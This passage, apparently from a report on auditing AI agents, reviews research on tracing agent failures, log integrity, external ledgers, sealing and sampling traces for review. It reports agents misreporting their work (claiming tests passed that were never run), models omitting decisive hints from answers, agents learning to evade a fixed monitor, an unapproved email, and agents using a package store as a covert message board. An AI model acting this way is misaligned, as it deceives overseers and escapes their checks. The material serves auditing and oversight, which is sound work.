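*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used all 126 of the short runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found the correct step in 45% to 50% of them, compared with about 12% for random choice. The two studies agree closely, but they don't independently confirm each other because they use the same benchmark. Both also concern mistakes made by GPT-4o agents, and the failures of newer agents may be easier or harder to trace.

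Zheng and colleagues suspected that models detect more than they report, so they trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from the internal activity of seven small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier was right in 48% of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right in 11% to 14%, depending on the prompt. The researchers conclude that the model has information about the failure that doesn't appear in its answers. They may be right, but part of the gap could be because the classifier learned from labelled failures in the same benchmark and the prompted model did not.

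A better method for reading traces won't help if the trace lacks the necessary information. Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from these outputs. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with complete traces, and measured the effect of removing parts of the traces. Their best method found the correct step in 30% of cases with the full trace, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the description of the task and system. They compared older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 30% is a poor guide to what is possible now. The drop is more informative, because a newer model can't read an input that nobody logged.

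Chen and colleagues also let their method rerun the system to test the steps it had flagged as possible causes. Accuracy rose from 30% to 33%, or six more failures out of 220. This gain is small, given that rerunning should be the best way to find causes. One likely reason is that the rerun tests only the flagged steps, so it can't find a cause that wasn't flagged in the first place.

Some of the errors in these tests may not be errors, because it is often unclear which step is the right answer. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that one run can contain several steps whose correction would have helped. Chen and colleagues use a different rule. If a fact-checking agent lets through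 a fact that another agent invented, they blame the fact-checking agent, because the run could still have succeeded until then. Under the earliest-step definition, the agent that invented the fact is to blame.

People also disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps they thought had contributed to each failure. All three agreed on only 16% of the marked steps, and just one person marked 56% of them. Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed more often, scoring 0.64 before they discussed the uncertain cases, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answer may therefore be reasonable even when it differs from the benchmark's label, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

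An auditor's choice between the two agents depends on what her client wants to fix. A developer who wants fewer invented facts should look at the first agent, and a manager who relies on the check should look at the second. If the auditor names one step as the cause, she should say which definition of cause she used and whether she reran the case or only read the trace.

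## Can a record be trusted when the audited system wrote it?

An auditor who uses a log to trace or rerun a decision relies on the log being right. In the refund example, the model wrote the stated reason and the harness wrote or copied nearly everything else, so the system under audit supplied almost all the evidence about itself. How much of that evidence the auditor can believe depends on the source of each entry, what that source could have left out or got wrong, and whether anyone else recorded the same events.

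### The agent's own account

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text often called thinking tokens. The answer may also include a reason, and an agent usually reports what it did after a long task. Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what drove the output.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to twelve models with publicly available weights. Each question came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option in 10,506 cases. Young then searched their thinking and their answers for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked":

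| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in 67% of these cases. The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint only in its thinking ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash, and GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. Models that followed the professor said so in both their thinking and their answer 59% of the time, while those that used improperly obtained information mentioned it only in their thinking 63% of the time.

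Young's word search can overcount, because its list includes "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning for other reasons. It also misses paraphrases. Young reports that in a companion study, the choice of method for judging faithfulness changed the result by up to 30 percentage points. The 10,506 cases also include any wrong answer that matched the hint, some of which the models would have given without it. Since the test used exam questions and no agents, the percentages probably don't carry over to a refund agent. The direction of the gap seems more likely to hold, because answers so rarely mentioned a hint that was missing from the thinking.

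A system can also mention a hint without relying on it. A stronger test is to change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the usual changes: skipping the reasoning, inserting mistakes into it, rewording it, or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is skipped, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

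*Position* (2026), a paper on making models' outputs consistent with one another, describes a version that suits auditors better, in which they change the factor the model called decisive. If the refund agent says it refused because 41 days is more than 30, the shop can rerun the case with a delivery date 20 days ago. If the agent still refuses, it had some other reason. If it grants the refund, the date did matter, but the stated reason may be incomplete because the staff remark may have mattered too.

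### Reports of finished work

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. A model listing the agent's actions from the report alone scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

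Both figures are low mainly because reports are short. Each claim could match at most one action, so four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions, and a perfect list of four actions would score only 0.13. Readers want a summary to be short, so leaving actions out is not in itself a fault.

When an agent followed its plan, the sequence of actions in its report tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. The measure is coarse, because it sorts everything into six kinds of action, and it doesn't show that the reports were false. But a reader who relies on the report may be least likely to learn of a departure from the plan in the sessions where the departure was largest.

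Some reports made claims that the log didn't support. One said "All tests pass", although the agent had searched the text of the test files but never run them. Another said that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared code, but the log ended with a status check. It is unclear how common this is. The researchers had a model judge the claims, but its verdicts agreed poorly with hand coding and it credited the agent too often. The hand coders found support for 36 of 99 claims, but the researchers chose those claims to cover the model's different verdicts, so the result doesn't give an overall rate.

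An agent's own text can still be useful evidence. If the thinking mentions the staff remark, the model had at least processed it, which is a good reason to rerun the case without it. If the thinking doesn't mention the remark, the auditor has learned very little. A specific claim also gives her something to look for in the log. In one report, the agent claimed to have posted a review comment, and the log contained the command that posted it. If the agent writes "All tests pass," she should look for the output of a test run and report if it is missing.

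### What a harness leaves out

An auditor will usually check the agent's text against the harness's log, so a gap in the log is more serious than a gap in the text. *Hearsay* examined sixteen agent frameworks to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None did. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen did not have even that. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code, and a model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. People did not check the judgements for this property.

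The researchers then ran five of the harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, for at most seven minutes per run. They did 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which they ran on only three of the harnesses. A separate program kept a *ledger*, its own record of what passed between the harness and the model and what happened on the machine.

The ledger revealed a fault in SWE-agent that nobody had planted. The harness accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one in a reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the log was missing 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent, and 19 of the 28 runs were missing at least one. Of the missing calls, 21 were sent in a reply with other calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't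 accept, and the researchers could not explain the other two.

For many claims these gaps are harmless, because the harness never ran the refused calls. They matter if an auditor wants to know what the agent *tried* to do, as in the earlier example of an email that the agent reworded after a policy check blocked it. The logs also look complete and orderly, so nothing in them would make her suspicious.

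Of 365 unaltered records from the three sets of runs, 33 had gaps or mislabelled entries that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of those, and the other harnesses did much better. An auditor can't tell from the log alone whether the record she is reviewing has these faults.

The researchers also modified aider, another of the five harnesses, to falsify its log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In 14 others it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. Each log had a hash chain, which exposes later changes. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it from the false log.

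### How well readers do with only the log

In *Hearsay*, three models read the records and tried to identify the fault the agent had worked on and determine whether the agent had fixed it. With the final code alone, no model succeeded in more than 17% of runs. When the models also had the harness's record, the failing test's output and a list of the code changes, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 74%. Most of the improvement seems to come from the harness's record, since Claude Sonnet 5 also reached 91% with that record alone, but 64% with only the test output and the code changes.

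Readers were much worse at noticing false records. The researchers copied 115 records and made one careful change to each copy. They deleted an entry, changed one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one) or added one. Readers saw the originals and the altered copies separately:

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
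| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it was suspicious of everything. Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall and still missed half.

Even Claude Sonnet 5's 5% false-alarm rate would make most flags wrong if few logs were false. With 10 false logs in 1,000, the model would flag about five of them and about 50 honest ones, so only one flag in eleven would be right. With Gemini, about one flag in fifty would be right.

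The models also overestimated how well their evidence was supported. Claude Sonnet 5 classified 87% of the passages it cited as resting on something other than the agent's own words, but under the researchers' rule the figure was 69%. The gap was larger for DeepSeek (94% against 48%) and Gemini (96% against 41%). Even the researchers' rule is lenient, because it counts tool output that the harness copied. Only 16% to 22% of the cited passages came from outside the harness.

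The wording of the question made a large difference to whether Claude Sonnet 5 caught an invented paragraph. When the researchers asked what had happened in the 14 runs with one, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report every time, but when they asked whether the record was a faithful account, it flagged all 14. The direct question didn't help with missing replies, where it called 7 of 14 records unfaithful but also 5 of 13 honest ones. A deleted reply may leave no trace in the record, whereas a reader can notice that a claim about tests has no test output near it.

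### Why a better reader would not be enough

Newer models may catch more alterations, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that some questions have no answer in the audited party's own records, however well someone reads them. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action it didn't take.
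- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge these records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the owner of the account gave it.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.

A *world* is one possible history, including the records it leaves. A rule that reaches verdicts using only the records it reads is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

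By the same-records lemma, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in two worlds that leave it identical records to read if the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule has to give the same verdict in both because it reads the same records, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them.

Suppose the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant of approval. In a second case, it also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log contains only *a* and *b* in both cases, so a reader can't use it to tell whether every email had a grant. A gateway's record of *c* would distinguish the two cases. Together with a complete grant log that contains no grant for *c*, it would contradict the claim that every email had a grant.

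No sound rule can ever return "supported" if, in every world, the agent could have taken one more action that broke the policy without changing the independent records. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, consider a second world where the agent takes the extra action and leaves it out of its log. The records are the same in both worlds, but the claim is false in the second, so the lemma requires "undecidable". An auditor who has only the agent's log is always in this position.

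A similar argument applies to authorization. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, such as the recipient, but the independent records don't show this approval for one action. Perhaps only the agent's software recorded it, or the independent record left out the recipient. Now compare a world where the claim is true with one where nobody gave that approval. The independent records are the same in both, because they don't show the approval. The agent's records can also be the same, because the assumption about invented entries covers actions, not approvals. So no sound rule can return "supported" when only the agent's own chat window recorded the confirmation.

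The lemma also confirms that a seal can't reveal an omission. If the agent sends an email and leaves it out of the log, the signatures and hashes are the same as if it had never sent the email, and the hashes still match any copy that an outsider holds.

The assumption that harnesses don't invent log entries is clearly false for some of them, since the modified aider did invent one. The impossible cases remain impossible without that assumption, because dropping it only adds more worlds that fit the same records. Dropping it does make violations harder to prove. For example, the evidence that the agent had sent tx-23, the email that went to a press address without a grant, came from the agent's own log.

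A more practical objection is that the lemma ignores probability. Under the lemma, a single conceivable omission makes a claim undecidable, even if everyone considers it very unlikely. Financial auditors routinely give opinions without ruling out every possible omission, and an auditor of agents might reasonably do the same. She would then need evidence of how often that kind of harness drops entries. *Hearsay* suggests that this rate varies greatly between harnesses, and the study needed an outside ledger to measure it.

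### How well an outside ledger works

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so the ledger program in *Hearsay* records events at both points. It logs each model request and reply, each process that starts, and each file that changes. Another program then compares the ledger with the harness's own log. It counts anything missing from the log as an omission, and anything found only in the log as an addition or a change. The researchers exempted text that the harness may legitimately write on its own.

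| Test | False records reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider, modified to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek runs, five log formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the original exemptions, 1 of 115 with later ones |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

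The GPT-5.5 runs are the most convincing because the researchers fixed every rule before the records existed. In the DeepSeek runs, they added exemptions after reading some of the records, which cut false alarms from 37 to 1. The comparison also reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 clean records, but those entries really were missing because SWE-agent had dropped the calls. Zero false alarms in 140 records is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%, or somewhat more given that the records all come from the same fourteen tasks.

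The researchers then gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add falsehoods that the rules would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the text had occurred at some point. A stricter version, which lets each ledger entry account for only one log entry, caught all 50 attempts in a second round. However, it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, while the original rules had flagged none of them.

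A harness can also give the model and the log the same false information. In another experiment, the researchers had a harness change a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the record of model traffic. But the operating system's exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, still showed that the test had failed. A check based on this code caught all 11 runs in which the harness hid a failure and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

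Giving the ledger to the reading models made them no better at naming the fault. The researchers didn't ask them to use the ledger to look for alterations, so it is unclear whether a person or a model could replace the comparison program.

The ledger can't confirm the prompts that the harness writes. It also doesn't hold the text of a run's last tool output, which never goes back to the model. One of the two alterations missed in the main GPT-5.5 test was in such an output. The study covers only short programming tasks and one operator, whom the researchers assumed to be honest.

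To test that last assumption, they asked the model provider for its own copies of the 708 calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

### How seals work

Like a ledger, a harness's log also needs protection from later changes. One form of protection is a hash chain, in which the software computes each entry's hash, or fingerprint, from the entry and the previous hash. An auditor can later recompute the hashes and compare them with the recorded ones.

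Suppose the shop's log had only three entries, and someone later changed the delivery date in the order lookup. The codes here are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Request | a3 | a3 |
| Order lookup | 7f | c1 |
| Refusal | 52 | 9e |

If the log still contains the original hashes, the auditor computes c1 for the order lookup but finds 7f in the log. The shop can avoid this mismatch by replacing 7f and 52 with c1 and 9e, so that the altered log passes. A digital signature doesn't prevent this if the shop holds the signing key, because the shop can sign the altered log too.

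An external checkpoint solves this problem. After writing the refusal, the shop sends the last hash, 52, to an outside party such as a public timestamping service. The altered log ends in 9e, which doesn't match the hash the shop sent. The outside party receives only the hash, not the customer's data. The shop can still rewrite an entry unnoticed before it sends the hash, so if it sends one hash a day, it has up to a day to do so.

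Larger systems arrange the hashes in a tree, which allows short proofs that a given record belongs to the log and that today's log contains all of yesterday's log, unchanged.

A checkpoint can't show that an entry was true when the shop wrote it. Attested execution tries to close part of this gap by proving which software produced the record:

1. The operator runs the agent's software in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that is designed to keep even the machine's administrator from interfering.
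2. The processor computes a hash of the code and its configuration. It puts this hash in a signed report that an auditor can trace to the hardware maker.
3. The software in the enclave signs each record with a key that the report ties to that code.
4. An outside party holds checkpoints of the log.
5. The auditor compares the hash in the report with the published hash of the approved code, then checks the key, the signatures and the checkpoints.

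If every check passes, the approved code wrote the records and nobody has changed them since the checkpoint. These checks would probably have exposed the modified aider, if the hash covered everything the program loaded. They would not have exposed SWE-agent's missing calls, because attestation only shows which code ran, and the unmodified release of SWE-agent dropped those calls.

Attestation can still help show that a log is complete. If someone has established that the approved code logs every action, the operator cannot leave one out. The auditor then only has to worry about actions taken outside the enclave, such as by a person using the agent's email account.

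### Grading the evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade records by who could have altered them without detection:

| Grade | Kind of evidence | Tampering that an auditor can newly detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None |
| 1 | Logs controlled by the provider | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | Signed logs with checkpoints held outside | Changes by the operator, host or provider after the checkpoint |
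| 3 | Records produced in attested execution | Records that the provider invented before the checkpoint |

Each grade includes the protection of the grades below it. No grade protects against someone who has compromised the enclave or the hardware maker's keys. The scale differs from the integrity levels of Nian and colleagues, which put digital signatures at the top.

An audit's evidence as a whole gets the lowest grade of any record that the opinion depends on, because someone who wants a favourable opinion needs to falsify only one of those records. An unsigned log that the shop controls would have grade 1. If the shop's auditor also relied on the agent's own report of its work, which would have grade 0, her evidence as a whole would have grade 0.

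Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults an auditor would catch at different grades. The calculation uses assumed rates, so its percentages are weak evidence about real audits. None of the four kinds of fault it includes requires grade 3 to catch. An organisation that isn't worried about a provider inventing records before the checkpoint may therefore get most of the benefit from grade 2.

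A record can have the top grade and still be misleading, because the grades don't measure how much the record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander take an example from Certisyn, a company that sells verification tools and had graded its own records. Certisyn regularly read 3,413 public web addresses and stored a hash of each response. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the response was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most its software would read.

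A hash of such a response is correct, but it would cover only the first 8,388,608 bytes even if Certisyn signed it and ran the software in an enclave. If only the rest of the page changed, the hash would stay the same, and a reader might conclude that the page had not changed. Similarly, if the shop's harness cut the order system's reply short, a perfect seal would protect only the shortened reply.

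Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record that an opinion depends on to carry a *scope declaration*, which states:

- whether the observation finished
- which population it came from
- what the writer excluded, and why

Without a declaration, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that the record covers. This rule is sensible, but whoever writes the record may also write the declaration. Certisyn's limit was known and could be reported. SWE-agent's log would probably have been declared complete, since researchers found the fault only by comparing the log with a ledger. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that a third party recalculate the exclusions from the stated population, which again requires a source other than the record.

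### What a second writer costs

*Hearsay*'s ledger took fairly little code to build, about 230 lines for the main mechanism and another 15 to 26 for each log format. The ledger has to be about 1.08 times the size of the records it checks, although the researchers' version was 2.78 times as large because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the ledger kept every version. Keeping the rules up to date may take more work than building the ledger. The 37 false alarms in the DeepSeek runs show what can happen when existing exemptions are applied to new logs.

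A company also has to decide who runs the second writer, since a ledger run by the harness's administrators would not be independent. The model provider's copy is a useful check on the administrators if the provider keeps one and will release it. But when a company such as OpenAI runs agents on its own models, it is both provider and operator, so the copy is not independent.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a full ledger stores a second copy of every customer's message. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limiting who can access them and how long they are stored. For the claim about external emails, the gateway could keep the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the program that sent the email, but not the text. Hashing doesn't protect a value with few possibilities, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer, because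 anyone with the hash can try them all until one matches.

A smaller ledger also detects less. The comparison in *Hearsay* found altered test results because it used the full text. A gateway that records only recipients and hashes can reveal a missing email, but not a false statement about a test. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose sealing only the records that an opinion will depend on, which puts less personal data in permanent storage. Someone then has to predict which records those will be, and the prediction may be wrong if a complaint is unforeseen.

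The shop could start with refusals, payments and external emails, where a false or missing record would do the most harm. These actions can all go through a gateway that the harness doesn't control. The gateway could also check for a valid approval before delivering an email, so it would block unapproved emails as well as record them.

Some actions don't pass through any gateway. An agent may start a script that keeps running after the model's last reply. *Hearsay*'s ledger would record that the script started and which files it changed, but not necessarily what it sent to other machines. *Hearsay* prevented such traffic by blocking every network route except the one to the model. A shop couldn't be as strict if its agent had to reach a courier and a mail server. Agents may also find routes that nobody expected, as they did before the Hugging Face attack, when they used a package store as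 a message board.

A gateway also can't record the agent's choice between two delivery dates, because that choice happens inside the model. An outside ledger could prove what the model received and wrote, but to find out why it refused the customer, the shop would still have to rely on the model's stated reason and on reruns.

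## Which records should be reviewed when nobody can read them all?

Even a trustworthy log is useful only if somebody reads it, and the shop doesn't have time to read much. Its agent handles about 30,000 requests a month. A reviewer who spends ten hours a month on traces, at two minutes each, can review 300 of them, or 1%.

A program can compare the delivery date with the 30-day limit in every refusal, or match every delivered email to a grant, so she doesn't need to sample records for these checks. Her 300 traces are for questions that require a person to read the record, such as whether the agent understood what the customer was asking for. A fault here means a decision that a careful reviewer would overturn.

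### What a random sample can show

In a simple random sample, every trace has the same chance of selection. Let p be the share of traces with a fault. A trace drawn at random is free of faults with probability 1 − p, and n such traces are all free of faults with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one fault is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Fault rate | Chance that 300 traces include a fault | Traces needed for a 95% chance |
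|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |

If one trace in 1,000 is faulty, the reviewer would have to read for about 100 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing a faulty one. The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole. Without that assumption, if exactly 30 of the month's 30,000 traces are faulty, reading about 2,850 gives the same chance, but the reviewer has time for only 300.

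Suppose she reads her 300 traces and finds no fault. To see how high the fault rate could still be, she can look for the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 clean traces, she can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%, which could still mean nearly 300 wrong decisions a month.

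All of this assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault she reads, but the people who checked a web agent's answers accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. If she misses half the faults, she finds them at half their true rate, so her upper bound on the fault rate doubles to 6/n, or 2%.

If she has the gateway's list of sent messages, she should also sample from it, because the harness's log may have gaps. A sample with no violations can't support a claim about every case, such as the March claim about emails, but it can put an upper limit on how common violations are.

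### Four ways to choose

A reviewer who reads a simple random sample of traces spends most of her time on ordinary cases. Most other ways of choosing traces find more faults per hour but reveal less about the ones she doesn't read.

| Selection | What it can estimate | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random: every trace has the same chance | The overall fault rate | Rare faults, and faults in small groups of cases |
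| Stratified: a random sample from each of several groups | A rate for each group, and an overall rate after weighting | Rare faults within a group |
| Risk-based: the traces that somebody expects to be worst | The rate among the chosen traces | Faults that nobody expected |
| Event-triggered: traces with an alert, an error or a complaint | The rate among those traces | Faults that look like ordinary work |

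Suppose the month's decisions are 27,000 refunds and 3,000 refusals. A random sample of 300 would include only about 30 refusals, although refusals are what customers complain about. The reviewer could draw 150 of each instead. If she finds 3 faults among the refunds (2%) and 15 among the refusals (10%), she can estimate 540 faulty refunds and 300 faulty refusals in the month, or 2.8% of all decisions. If she divided the 18 faults by the 300 traces without weighting them, she would report 6%.

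With risk-based selection, she would rank the traces by how likely or how serious a fault seems, perhaps putting large amounts and new prompt versions first, and read from the top. If the ranking is good and she wants to fix faults, this is the best use of her ten hours. But she learns nothing about the low-ranked traces she doesn't reach. OpenAI made a similar choice when it concentrated its monitors on internal coding, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing research work.

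Event-triggered selection is what most organisations already do. Suppose 100 traces in the month set off an alert or a complaint, and the reviewer finds faults in 20 of them. A fault rate of 20% among the alerts is no guide to the other 29,900 traces. To learn about those, she has to read some. If she spends the rest of her time on a random 200 of them and finds 2 faults, each of those 200 traces represents 149.5 others like it, counting itself. Her estimate is then:

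20 + (2 × 149.5) = 319 faults, or 1.1% of the month's decisions

On these figures, more than nine-tenths of the faults never set off an alert. The estimate is very rough, because finding 2 faults in 200 traces is consistent with anything from about 40 to 1,070 faults among all the traces without alerts. Reading a larger sample would narrow that range.

Each trace's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, so the method fails if that chance is zero. If the reviewer had read only alerts, reweighting could not have given her an overall rate. The transcripts from the Hugging Face investigators' first two visits had a similar limitation.

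### When the choice is predictable

A fixed rule for choosing traces also lets people work out how to avoid review. If the shop reviews every refund above $500, an employee can split a $600 refund into two of $300. An agent could learn to do the same if its training rewarded refunds that nobody questioned. In some research, agents trained against a fixed monitor have learned to evade it.

If every trace has some chance of selection, nobody can be sure that an improper refund will escape review. At a 1% chance per trace, someone who makes 20 improper refunds a month has an 18% chance of having at least one reviewed that month, and a 91% chance over a year. This is a modest deterrent, but a stronger one than the $500 rule, under which the chance was zero.

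The shop should send the log's last hash to an outside party before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise, the shop could learn which traces the auditor will read and alter them before sending the hash. The auditor should draw the sample using random numbers that the shop could not have predicted.

### Letting a model read everything

A model can read far more than 300 traces, but it normally has to reread them all for each new question. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this rereading in *Write Once, Check Many*. One model reads each run once, without knowing what questions will follow, and writes a factual summary of what the agent did. Another model then checks the summary alone against each new rule and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They call the summary a ledger, but it is condensed from the log, unlike the independent record in *Hearsay*.

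The 900 runs came from three existing benchmarks. SHADE-Arena supplied 300, including 150 in which the agent completed a hidden harmful task alongside its assigned one. Another 300 came from τ-bench, where agents serve airline and retail customers, and 300 came from a telecom version of it. The rules ranged from a ban on one action, such as a purchase, to rules that combine facts, such as "no email to an address the user never mentioned". A script worked out the right answers from the tool results.

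The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that the reader scores a randomly chosen violation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen compliant run, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5. The same small model, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, wrote and read the summaries, and it also read the full logs for comparison. The last row comes from a separate set of 159 runs in which agents operated a computer:

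| Rules checked | Summary | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, one forbidden action | 0.889 | 0.884 |
| SHADE-Arena, several facts combined | 0.777 | 0.703 |
| τ-bench, one forbidden action | 0.938 | 0.830 |
| τ-bench, the same rules without tool names | 0.920 | 0.769 |
| Computer use, sabotage | 0.770 | 0.896 |

The small model probably did better with summaries than with full logs because it loses track of the relevant actions in a long log. The median SHADE-Arena log is about 28,000 tokens. When the researchers had the model list the relevant actions before deciding, they no longer found a significant difference. On some sets of rules, a larger model with 31 billion parameters did better with the full log than the small model did with summaries, but on others it did worse. Most of the summaries' advantage on combined facts came from one rule, about unmentioned recipients.

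Checking eight rules on a SHADE-Arena run used 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a summary and 240,000 without one. For a single rule, the summary used slightly more tokens, because a model has to write it first. The saving also depends on checking the rules in separate requests. In a test with ten rules in one request, reading the full log was about as accurate as using the summary and used about as many tokens.

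### What the summaries lost

A summary can help answer a later question only if it kept the relevant fact, and many did not. Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. Free-form summaries recorded that detail alongside the action 71% of the time. Summaries with seven fixed sections did so 30% of the time, or 57% when the researchers had trained the model to write them. One summary written without that training combined ten purchases into a single line and omitted the amount that a spending rule depended on.

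The summaries did worst where the evidence was in long text. In the computer-use runs, most of the log was file contents and command output, and the summaries left out much of what a reader needed. They also did worse than the full log on two rules about what a message said or whether the user had asked for something. In the telecom runs, where customers could also use tools, the summaries often did not record who had acted.

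For the refund agent, a summary would probably keep the 41 days, the policy and the refusal. It might well drop the customer's remark that a neighbour had taken in the parcel, which is what makes her case doubtful. If the harness logs the details of each tool call, a simple script that lists them may be enough for rules about a single action. On τ-bench, such a script scored 0.963 on those rules, though it had access to details missing from half the logs given to the models. It scored no better than chance on τ-bench's rules about combinations of facts.

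### False alarms and misses

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. On the SHADE-Arena rules that combine facts, each reader's threshold was set to allow false alarms on at most 10% of compliant runs. At that limit, the small model caught 60% of violations when it read summaries but only 6% when it read full logs. The larger model caught 45% from full logs.

Suppose the shop's reader did as well as the best of these, and 1% of the month's 30,000 runs broke a rule. The model would catch 180 of the 300 violations and wrongly flag up to 2,970 other runs. At that upper limit, about one flag in 18 would be right, and reading all 3,150 flagged runs would take 105 hours. The 120 missed violations would be among the 26,850 unflagged runs.

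The reviewer could sample flagged and unflagged runs separately, reading 150 of each. She would expect to find eight or nine violations among the flagged runs. She would have about an even chance of finding any among the unflagged ones, so she would need several months of samples to estimate what the model misses. Without these samples, she would learn of the misses only when somebody complained. OpenAI could use the same method to estimate what its internal monitor misses.

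### Patterns that no single run shows

A reviewer who reads one trace at a time could easily miss patterns that are visible only across many runs, such as many of the Hugging Face agents stopping at the same time.

Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, describe a system that looks for such patterns in three steps:

1. "Scouts", which are models, read a sample of runs and propose hypotheses.
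2. "Investigators", also models, each take one hypothesis and test it on every run. They label it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.
3. A coordinating model writes a report of the confirmed patterns, stating how common each one is and citing the runs that show it.

In one example, agents could write Python code to help answer difficult academic questions. In 94 of the 112 runs where an agent used Python and got the answer wrong, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics. In 19 runs the agent cross-checked its work, but the checks tested only whether the calculation was consistent with itself, so none of them found the error. A search for error messages would have found nothing in these runs.

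The strongest evidence for the system is that experts who used its reports to modify an agent's harness raised the agent's performance by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for the best alternative system. A model that compared reports in pairs also preferred the system's reports 76% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. That same model had written all the reports, but a judging model from another company ranked the systems similarly.

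These results are encouraging for developers, who can try a suggested fix and see whether it works. An auditor would need to know how many of the confirmed patterns were false, which the results don't show. A system that tests many hypotheses can confirm false ones by luck. If it tested 20 false hypotheses and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The investigators also test each hypothesis on all the runs, including the ones it came from. An auditor could guard against both problems by holding back some runs and checking the confirmed patterns on those.

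### Finding the decisions in a long run

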